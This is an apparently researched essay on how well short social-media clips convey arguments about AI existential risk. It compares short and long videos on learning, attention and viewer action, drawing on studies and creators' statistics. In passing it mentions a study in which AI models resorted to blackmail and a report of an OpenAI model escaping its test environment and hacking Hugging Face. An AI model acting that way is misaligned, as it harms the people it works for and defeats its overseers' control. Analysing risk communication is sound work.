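The template has eight scenes of 18 to 22 words, or about 160 words, which is about as long as the one-minute script of Carlsmith's six premises. One scene holds the opening line, two the context, two the findings, two the relevance to viewers and one the conclusion. None covers limitations. The system protects uncertainty in one way, by turning flat claims in the opening line into questions, so "AI causes X" becomes "Could AI cause X?" This takes no extra time, but few viewers would find a question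 like "Could AI kill us all?" cautious.

Eighteen researchers each made a video from one of their own papers. Sixteen used a script without changing it, and they most often gave accuracy as the reason for their choice. One chose a duller opening because some of the other scripts contained mistakes. Half of the researchers felt that the video oversimplified their work, but they generally accepted this as necessary in a short video.

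The researchers had more trouble with the pictures. The video model put glittery butterflies into a scene about mixed-ability classrooms and chains into one about stereotypes in AI models. Styles also changed from scene to scene. The researchers wanted finer control, including a way to redo the narration, as they already could with the images.

The accuracy of PaperTok's scripts depends partly on who uses the tool. Researchers can reject a script that gets their own paper wrong. Most people who make AI-risk clips are retelling somebody else's work, as Drew Spartz did with Anthropic's blackmail study, and would miss more of the errors.

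The team also recruited 100 viewers online, who joined the researchers in rating videos from PaperTok and two existing tools on a five-point scale. SciSpace narrates a summary over the paper's figures, and PDFtoBrainrot reads a slangy summary over video-game footage. PaperTok scored 3.91 for engagement, compared with 2.94 for SciSpace and 2.92 for PDFtoBrainrot. For information and accuracy, it scored about the same as SciSpace and higher than PDFtoBrainrot.

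However, nobody tested what the viewers had learned. Viewers who haven't read a paper can only judge how accurate a video about it seems, and a confident mistake may seem very accurate. Engagement is also a poor measure of learning. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people lessons on AI topics such as bias in language models. Interactive simulations helped them learn, but engagement alone did not predict how much.

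### Seven clips or one documentary

Two research groups compared short and long versions of the same material and got opposite results. *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Meiting Wei, Guang-Heng Dong and colleagues in China. Students watched either ten continuous minutes of a travel documentary or five to seven clips of related footage. Both versions had the same facts and number of spoken words, but the clips had filler between them, such as silent drone shots.

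In the first experiment, 180 students thought they were taking a break and then faced a surprise quiz. In the second, 185 students knew a test was coming. Those who watched clips scored lower both times, and in the second experiment they also forgot a larger share overnight. Petrova (2026), in *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory*, reports that students in a companion experiment with 57 participants got 43% correct after seven clips and 66% after one continuous video.

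In *The Reel Deal*, Stavrinou, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) found that students scored higher on a quiz after watching short videos than after watching a lecture. One group of the study's 62 students watched a 10-to-15-minute introductory lecture on programming or machine learning. The other group watched five or six reels of 30 to 60 seconds each, which GPT-4 had picked out of the same lecture. The reel group averaged 93.9% on the six-question quiz, compared with 79.7% for the lecture group, and finished it two minutes sooner.

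These students could go back to the videos during the quiz, and both groups did so about three times on average. Because the reel group didn't look back more often than the lecture group, Stavrinou and colleagues argue that the reels taught better. But looking back once helps more when the answer is in a short reel on a single topic, and some of the lecture group complained that they couldn't easily find the part they needed. The scores therefore reflect both what students learned and how easily they could find answers, while Wei's students had to rely on memory.

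The reels also covered the lecture in order, one step per reel, whereas Wei's clips imitated the interruptions of a feed. If a creator made six clips, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, viewers might therefore learn more from watching them as a playlist than from seeing them in a feed, which wouldn't keep them together.

Neither experiment fully shows what is lost when a long video is shortened. Wei's clips kept every fact and the reels sampled the whole lecture, but a typical podcast clip keeps only one passage. *Lotus* (2025) examined 20 YouTube videos, averaging 18 minutes, and the Shorts their creators made from them. Thirteen of the Shorts were highlights and seven were summaries. A viewer who remembered all of a highlight could still know almost nothing about the argument it came from.

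Long videos keep more of the facts, but fewer people finish them. In *An analytical and experimental study of the energy transition discourse on YouTube* (2025), almost 75% of the audience watched the brief videos, but only 15% watched the complete ones to the end. Wei's students watched for ten minutes because they were in an experiment, so the 66% overstates what a long video teaches the people who click on it.

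The most encouraging evidence for careful creators comes from medical research. In *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*, a randomised experiment, adolescents and young adults either read a standard consent form or watched a video in the style of social media. The video group answered 80.3% of 11 comprehension questions correctly, and the readers 78.6%. Much of a consent form consists of caveats, such as what might go wrong and when a participant may leave. Short video can evidently convey caveats when its makers have to include them and viewers expect to make a decision based on them. Makers of clips about AI don't have to include caveats, and people scrolling past those clips don't expect to make a decision based on them.

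### Years of scrolling are a different question

Much of the research behind headlines about short videos and attention concerns viewing habits rather than individual clips. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short video more tended to have poorer attention, with a correlation of −0.38 (where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Differences in use would then account statistically for about 14% of the differences in attention. Silicon Canals reports that compulsive use had a much stronger link to poor cognition than minutes watched did.

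Many of these studies, as esanum's *TikTok and Co* notes, measured viewing and attention at the same time, so their correlations don't show what causes what. People who find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos, or poor sleep may lead to both heavier viewing and poorer concentration.

*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 and under. Heavy use, typically four hours a day or more, was associated with inattention, impulsivity and anxiety. But 88% of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time, and all of them relied on self-reported viewing. Definitions of excessive use ranged from over two hours a day to over seven. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

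If heavy use of short videos harms attention, it presumably does so whether the videos are about AI or cooking, so the harm is not an objection to any particular clip about AI.

Experiments on single sessions offer better evidence of cause, and they are more relevant to AI clips because people usually see these clips mid-session. *Swiping more, thinking less* found that swiping through the feed, not the content of the videos, made people less inclined to think analytically. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, people who had just watched short videos did not benefit from extra time to prepare for a change of task, while people who had watched a documentary or nothing did. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and describes a specific, temporary effect, not a general loss of mental flexibility.

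*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* found that students aged 19 to 25 were worse at remembering to do things they had planned after watching short videos for 40 minutes. The experiment included no shorter sessions. If the result holds more widely, a viewer who decides to email a representative and then keeps scrolling may forget to do it.

These findings suggest that viewers may already be less able to question a clip when it begins. They also raise a doubt about Cao, Lee and Peng's hope of harnessing fear. In *Swiping more, thinking less*, a drop in positive mood helped to explain the drop in analytic thinking, so frightening videos might have a similar effect. But fear of something specific is different from feeling less cheerful, and it might lead a person to look for more information.

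### Messages about extinction

A few studies have tested messages about AI risk directly. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports on 500 people who saw articles or videos on the subject. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, awareness of the risk increased in 26% to 64% of participants, and videos raised it more than articles did. The study didn't measure how long the change lasted.

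*Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 participants each, so the share for any one item has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A more basic problem is that a higher estimate doesn't measure learning. One person's estimate might rise from 13% to 20% because they understood why an AI system could seek power, and another's because a famous scientist looked worried.

People can still give high estimates of existential risk from AI after a longer discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. They had chosen to attend, so they aren't comparable to people who happened on a clip. Attendees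 also reported how confident they were in their estimates, and experiments on clips could measure this too.

Campaigners have mostly tested which messages people like. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. The most successful story began with current problems, including jobs and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and after that to future catastrophe.

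That order has a drawback in a feed, where people who leave after 14 seconds would hear about jobs but not about loss of control. Dial tests also record approval, and people can approve of a message they have misunderstood.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a more informative design. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos: one about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or one on an unrelated economic theorem. After the video, participants take a comprehension check and then answer questions about jobs, redistribution and AI regulation. The trial's dates were 16 to 27 June 2026, and its registry entry lists no results yet. The trial concerns jobs rather than extinction, and no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a one-minute clip or a longer video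 about existential risk and then tested what they understood.

### What a decisive test would measure

Such an experiment could use a working copy of a feed, like the one Incerti and colleagues built, and let people swipe the video away. It would randomly assign them to a one-minute clip, the same clip without its main caveats, a ten-minute video making the same case, or a clip about something else. The analysis should include everyone who was offered each video, even those who left after three seconds. Otherwise the long video would look more effective than it is, because the people who finish long videos are more patient.

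| Outcome | Possible question | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of premises | "Why do some researchers think AI could take control from people?" | The answer includes several of Carlsmith's six steps |
| Recall of caveats | "Was the company in the blackmail test real? What else could the models have done?" | Viewers remember the fictional company and the forced choice |
| Grasp of the argument | "Suppose researchers found a reliable way to make AI safe. How would your estimate change?" | The estimate falls |
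| Calibrated belief | "Is this statement true, and how sure are you?" | People who are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time |

Researchers can't score a 10% estimate of extinction risk as right or wrong, but they can test viewers' calibration on factual statements and on forecasts that resolve within a few months. A clip that makes viewers more confident without making them more accurate has misinformed them, even if their estimate of extinction risk moves the way its maker hoped.

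Researchers should repeat all four measures after about six weeks. *The Effectiveness of Video Animations*, a review of health videos, found better recall in 11 of 15 studies, but 10 of those 11 tested people immediately. One of those ten also tested people six weeks later and found that the benefit had gone. Different people should take the early and late tests, because answering a quiz is a form of practice.

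The experiment would need about 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the debunking study's. The late test would need about 810 per group at the start if a third never came back. With four groups for each test, the total is roughly 5,400 people, fewer than Incerti and colleagues recruited.

The same data could narrow the dispute over how well Michaël Trazzi's TikToks get their message across. Researchers could use a video by Robert Miles, whose work was the standard for fidelity, as the ten-minute video and one of Trazzi's as the short clip, then compare how much of each message viewers remembered per minute watched.

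## Whether clips lead viewers to longer material

An experiment like that would measure what people take from a single video, but Michaël Trazzi never expected one clip to be enough. His case for clips relies partly on a funnel, in which viewers supposedly move from a clip to longer material and then to action. If many viewers do, it matters less that a clip leaves out most of the argument, but if hardly any do, most will hear only what is in the clip.

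### Progressive exposure

Trazzi calls his version of the idea "progressive exposure". He argues that most people who ended up working in AI safety came across the subject several times, from different sources, before they acted on it. A clip can be one of those encounters even if the viewer clicks on nothing. If it interests them, the feed will show them more, and curious viewers will eventually find the longer material themselves. He therefore sees little need to push viewers towards a link or a careers adviser.

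The part about the feed is well supported. The software-run accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' tests only had to watch videos on a topic for their feeds to fill up with it. But a TikTok feed mostly supplies more clips. Twenty clips can convey more of the argument than one if, for example, one explains why companies race and another explains why an AI system might seek power, but they can also all repeat the same alarming claim. Nothing in TikTok's description of its software suggests that it selects clips to supply the premises a viewer is missing.

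Trazzi illustrates the need for repetition with his own experience of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. He first heard Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on a podcast, then read the text while listening to the audio version. He later watched two long videos about it and then cut clips from several interviews with Kokotajlo, and he says he still lacks much of the background research. His experience is good evidence that one encounter isn't enough, but weaker evidence that clips lead viewers to longer material, because he started with a long podcast and came to the clips last, as their editor.

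Progressive exposure is also hard to test. If someone sees five clips this year and reads a book in 2028, TikTok's statistics won't record the book, so neither a low click rate nor a high view count can show whether the idea is right.

### Eleven thousand followers from one clip

Trazzi's clip of Eric Schmidt had 1.4 million views by mid-September 2025. Trazzi used its statistics to answer Neel Nanda's doubt that people who scroll idly engage with what they see. TikTok reported a completion rate of 15.5%, from which he estimated that about 217,000 people watched to the end. The clip also brought in about 11,000 followers, equal to 0.8% of its views. Assuming that all of them had finished the clip, he calculated that 5% of the finishers wanted more.

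Trazzi's retention figures don't quite agree. He also reported that 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point and 10% at the end. If 10% is right, only 140,000 people finished the clip, and about 8% of them followed. TikTok may count a viewer as finished shortly before the last second, but Trazzi doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 0.8% figure is the same either way. Both completion figures also support his observation that most people who got halfway stayed to the end, although more than four in five viewers had left by the halfway point.

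For a small channel, 11,000 followers is a lot. This one clip probably accounts for about two thirds of the growth in Trazzi's following over roughly the same weeks. But following takes one tap, and followers get more clips, some of them about the privacy of chat logs. The follower count doesn't show that anyone went on to watch a long interview with Schmidt or anybody else. Trazzi's statistics wouldn't have recorded anyone who did, because they would have watched it on another channel.

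### Blair's reply and Spartz's doubts

Trazzi gave Alice Blair as an example of someone he hoped to reach, but she replied that she had never used TikTok. She had been reading LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their ideas, well before she heard of the app. She suspected that many of the most self-directed people avoid such feeds altogether. Her case doesn't prove much, but it undercuts the example Trazzi chose.

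He granted that more of the people he wanted might be watching long videos or reading LessWrong, but replied that what mattered was whether TikTok's viewers would have found the long material anyway. If they wouldn't, clips reach people nobody else is reaching. He added that someone who avoids TikTok might still hear about a clip from a friend over lunch. These are fair points, but people who would never have found a two-hour interview on their own are probably also less inclined to watch one after seeing a clip.

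Drew Spartz, who had chosen not to make clips, still called them "probably useful" for introducing people to the subject. But he doubted that short-form creators could get viewers to buy a product or join an online chat group, let alone a protest. He also noticed that people who make only short videos usually struggle to move to long ones, while people who make long videos can make short ones fairly easily. This pattern suggests that audiences don't move easily from short videos to long ones.

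### Two thousand emails

The clearest figures on whether viewers act come from Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel. On 30 May 2025 it released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick was to email political representatives with a tool built by ControlAI. According to Trazzi, at most 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails. That rate, at least 2.5%, is about three times the rate at which the Schmidt clip's viewers tapped a button to follow.

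ControlAI also worked with the animation channel Rational Animations on a film that drew 1.4 million views. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, though he gives no number. Even 2,000 emails would have been only 0.14% of views. He thinks Siliconversations got more because it spent its whole video on sending the email, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link.

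The 2.5% would probably fall with a larger audience. A title that promises a trick attracts people who are ready to try one, and a single person can send several emails. Neither video is a clip, so we can't conclude from the comparison that clips would do worse. But viewers may act without first working through hours of material if somebody gives them one easy thing to do. A one-minute clip is long enough to include such a request, although Trazzi left requests out because they made people swipe away. Nobody seems to have published how many emails an AI clip produced.

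### Shorts and long videos on YouTube

YouTube should be the easiest place to lead viewers from a clip to a long video, because both are in the same app. Yet YouTube warns in a guide for creators that some people watch only Shorts and "may never naturally click on a 10-minute video". Others browse Shorts to find new channels before committing to anything longer. The guide gives no estimate of either group's size. YouTube advises creators to attach a link to the long video and to mention it in the last five seconds of the Short. If a Short kept viewers at the same rate as the Schmidt clip, only 10% to 15% would still be watching by then. The warning about Shorts-only viewers is more believable because YouTube has an interest in persuading creators to make both formats.

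The Financial Times reported that senior YouTube staff were worried about Shorts taking viewers from long videos, according to Tubefilter's *Shorts are on the rise* (2023). In *Shorts on the Rise*, Rajendran, Creusy and Garnes (2024) looked for this effect on 250 channels with at least 100,000 subscribers each, comparing the long videos each channel released before and after its first Short. They found an average drop of about 744,000 views per channel, but the drop was statistically significant only for channels with over five million subscribers. Education and news channels, the closest category to AI explainers, were little affected.

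I don't put much weight on the 744,000 figure. The study has no comparison group of channels that never made Shorts, and a creator whose long videos are already losing viewers has a good reason to try Shorts. The older videos also had more time to collect views. Rajendran and colleagues, who work for an influencer-marketing company, corrected for this with a formula in which a video ten times as old as another is expected to have only 12% more views. If the real advantage is larger, part of the drop comes from the formula.

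A much bigger study, *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (Violot, Elmas and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 17 million videos that about 70,000 channels had posted in 2021 and 2022. By the end of that period, the average Short had about five times as many views as the average regular video. The ratio was almost 13 for nonprofits and activism, but this is weak evidence that Shorts would help AI safety groups, because the category was tiny and a few hits could have produced the figure. But the median Short had only 1,986 views, while half of the videos lasting 10 to 30 minutes had at least 5,800.

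Violot and colleagues counted views rather than following individual viewers, so they can't tell whether anyone went from a Short to a long video. They did find that channels that took up Shorts posted long videos less often. Viewers who want longer material may then find that a creator has spent the week on clips and has nothing longer to offer.

Newer figures suggest that short videos have not displaced long ones. Tubefilter (2025) reports a finding by the research company Digital i that American adults were spending 8% more time on long YouTube videos than in October 2023, and slightly less on short ones. But Tubefilter's *Are YouTube viewers treating long-form videos like Shorts?* (2026) describes a study by Metricool, a social-media analytics company, which concluded that people now treat long videos more like Shorts and click away earlier. If so, viewers who click from a clip to an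 hour-long interview may watch only a few minutes of it.

The best evidence that clips cause people to watch something longer comes from Chinese entertainment. In April 2021, a boycott forced the Chinese version of TikTok to remove condensed clips of full-length works more actively. *Pirating Foes or Creative Friends?*, a study in the journal Marketing Science, found that the removals cut demand for the full works on a major streaming platform by about 3%, apparently because the clips had been helping people discover them. Because the boycott came from outside the app, the study is much closer to an experiment than a before-and-after comparison of channels that chose to make Shorts.

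The effect was small, though it might have been larger if the removal had been complete. It was stronger for works of higher quality or with a more fascinating storyline, so it may apply less to material about AI risk. People who watch a condensed thriller may want to see how the plot unfolds, but a viewer who hears in a clip that AI could kill everyone already knows the conclusion and has to be curious about the reasons. Clips might therefore help Spartz's stories about an AI takeover more than they would help an interview about alignment.

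### Podcasts that publish clips

In his reply to Blair, Trazzi recalled that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said "somewhere" that 30% of his podcast's growth came from short videos. Patel may have said that, but in a question-and-answer episode from March 2025 he gave a higher figure, saying that YouTube Shorts were responsible for "at least half the growth of the podcast or something". He didn't explain how he had worked this out or say whether he meant growth in subscribers or in listeners. The difference matters because a person who subscribes after watching a Short may never play an episode.

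Moments later he added, "We've never cracked TikTok." Trazzi posted on YouTube too, but he had cited the 30% to defend a project built around TikTok. Patel also takes his clips from his own show, so a viewer who likes a Short can find the whole conversation on the same channel. A TikTok viewer who likes one of Trazzi's clips has to work out which podcast it came from, leave the app and search for it. Patel's experience is therefore a good reason for podcasters to make Shorts from their own episodes, but a much weaker reason to fund a TikTok channel of other people's interviews.

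Sounds Profitable's *The Podcast Discovery Playbook 2026* (2026), a survey report on 3,791 American podcast listeners, offers better evidence that TikTok leads people to longer material. Of these listeners, 15% credited TikTok with helping them find their favourite show, compared with 40% for YouTube and 14% for Instagram, and people could name more than one source. Among listeners aged 18 to 34, TikTok's share was 27%. Those who named TikTok listened to podcasts for 3.7 hours a week, compared with 2.9 for all listeners, so they were evidently willing to listen to something long. They tended to prefer comedy, true crime and pop culture. According to Net Influencer, a podcast company sponsored the survey.

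But the survey started with people who already listen to podcasts, so it shows how many listeners came from TikTok, while the funnel claim is about how many TikTok viewers become listeners. Suppose 150 of a podcast's 1,000 devoted listeners found it through clips. If 10,000 people saw the clips, 1.5% of them became devoted listeners. If ten million did, the share is 0.0015%. Podcasters seldom publish both how many people saw their clips and how many of them became listeners. Willison (2026), a programmer, says a 48-second clip from a podcast he appeared on drew over 1.1 million views on X. He doesn't mention how many of those viewers went on to the full conversation, which lasted an hour and 40 minutes.

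Timing may explain why few people click straight away. According to Sounds Profitable's *The Podcast Atlas, Part 3*, people mostly watch podcast clips while scrolling through other social media or killing time, when they are unlikely to start a 40-minute episode. They have to remember the show until later, which the memory experiment on students suggests may be harder after a long session of short videos. Some evidently do remember, since 78% of people who use YouTube for podcasts in the discovery survey found shows by searching for a title or a host. A clip that clearly names its source could therefore lead people to the full interview without their clicking a link. This is the best evidence for Trazzi's view that counting clicks misses part of the effect.

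Creators who want viewers to click through to a longer video may have to cut more of the argument. Adobe surveyed 507 YouTube creators, and 49% said Shorts under 30 seconds were their most effective tool for sending people to long videos. The survey recorded creators' opinions and did not measure traffic. If they are right, the clips that best lead viewers to a full explanation have room for about 75 words, half the length of the script that covered Carlsmith's six premises.

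### Long videos that found their own audience

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, went straight to long videos. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel called AI in Context and released two, one about *AI 2027* and one about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The team had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By the end of the year it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. The second had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. Each video averaged a little over nine minutes per view.

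Little of this traffic can have come directly from clips on other platforms. The team reports that 4% of the first video's traffic came from outside YouTube, and 1.1% of the second's. For *AI 2027* that is about 356,000 views, some of which presumably came from links in group chats and newsletters. The figure wouldn't include people who came from a Short, or who saw a clip on TikTok and later searched for the video. The team prepared shorter cuts for other platforms but doesn't report how they performed.

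The table compares what viewers did after the videos for which figures exist. The actions differ in difficulty, so it isn't a ranking.

| Video | Views | Recorded action | Actions per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt clip on TikTok | 1.4 million | 11,000 follows | 0.8 |
| Siliconversations | At most 80,000 | Over 2,000 emails | At least 2.5 |
| Rational Animations with ControlAI | 1.4 million | "Many fewer" emails | Probably under 0.15 |
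| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million | 197,000 subscriptions | 2.2 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | 2.7 million | 50,000 subscriptions | 1.9 |

Cost also favours reaching people with a long video directly over leading them to it through clips. Including staff time, the *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, or 1.8 cents a view. Trazzi's four funded weeks of clips cost $8,000 and drew about 5 million views. To match the *AI 2027* video's cost per view, about 9% of those views would have had to lead to a view of a long video. To match the MechaHitler video, which cost 6.4 cents a view, about 2.5% would have had to. That is still three times the share of the Schmidt clip's viewers who followed the channel.

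This comparison favors long videos. Both of the long videos were hits made by a professional crew, and 80,000 Hours promoted the first in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. Another team could spend $160,000 and reach almost nobody. The calculation also leaves out what clips teach by themselves. Still, for a funder who wants people to watch long videos, a good long video looks like the better use of money. To be worth funding, clips would have to bring in people who would never otherwise come across the long video. Many of those people are presumably the Shorts-only viewers in YouTube's guide, who are the least likely to click on it.

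The next step, from watching to acting, is just as poorly measured. The AI in Context team says it lacks good data on who watches its videos or whether they change what viewers do. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but hasn't decided what to ask them to do.

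Longer material doesn't always contain the argument that a clip leaves out. Matt Reardon criticised the *AI 2027* video mainly for not making an argument, and another critic complained that it didn't mention how heavily the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. The team credits much of the video's success to its being a story. If Reardon is right, someone who went from a clip to that video would learn about one possible future in detail, but not why anyone should expect it.
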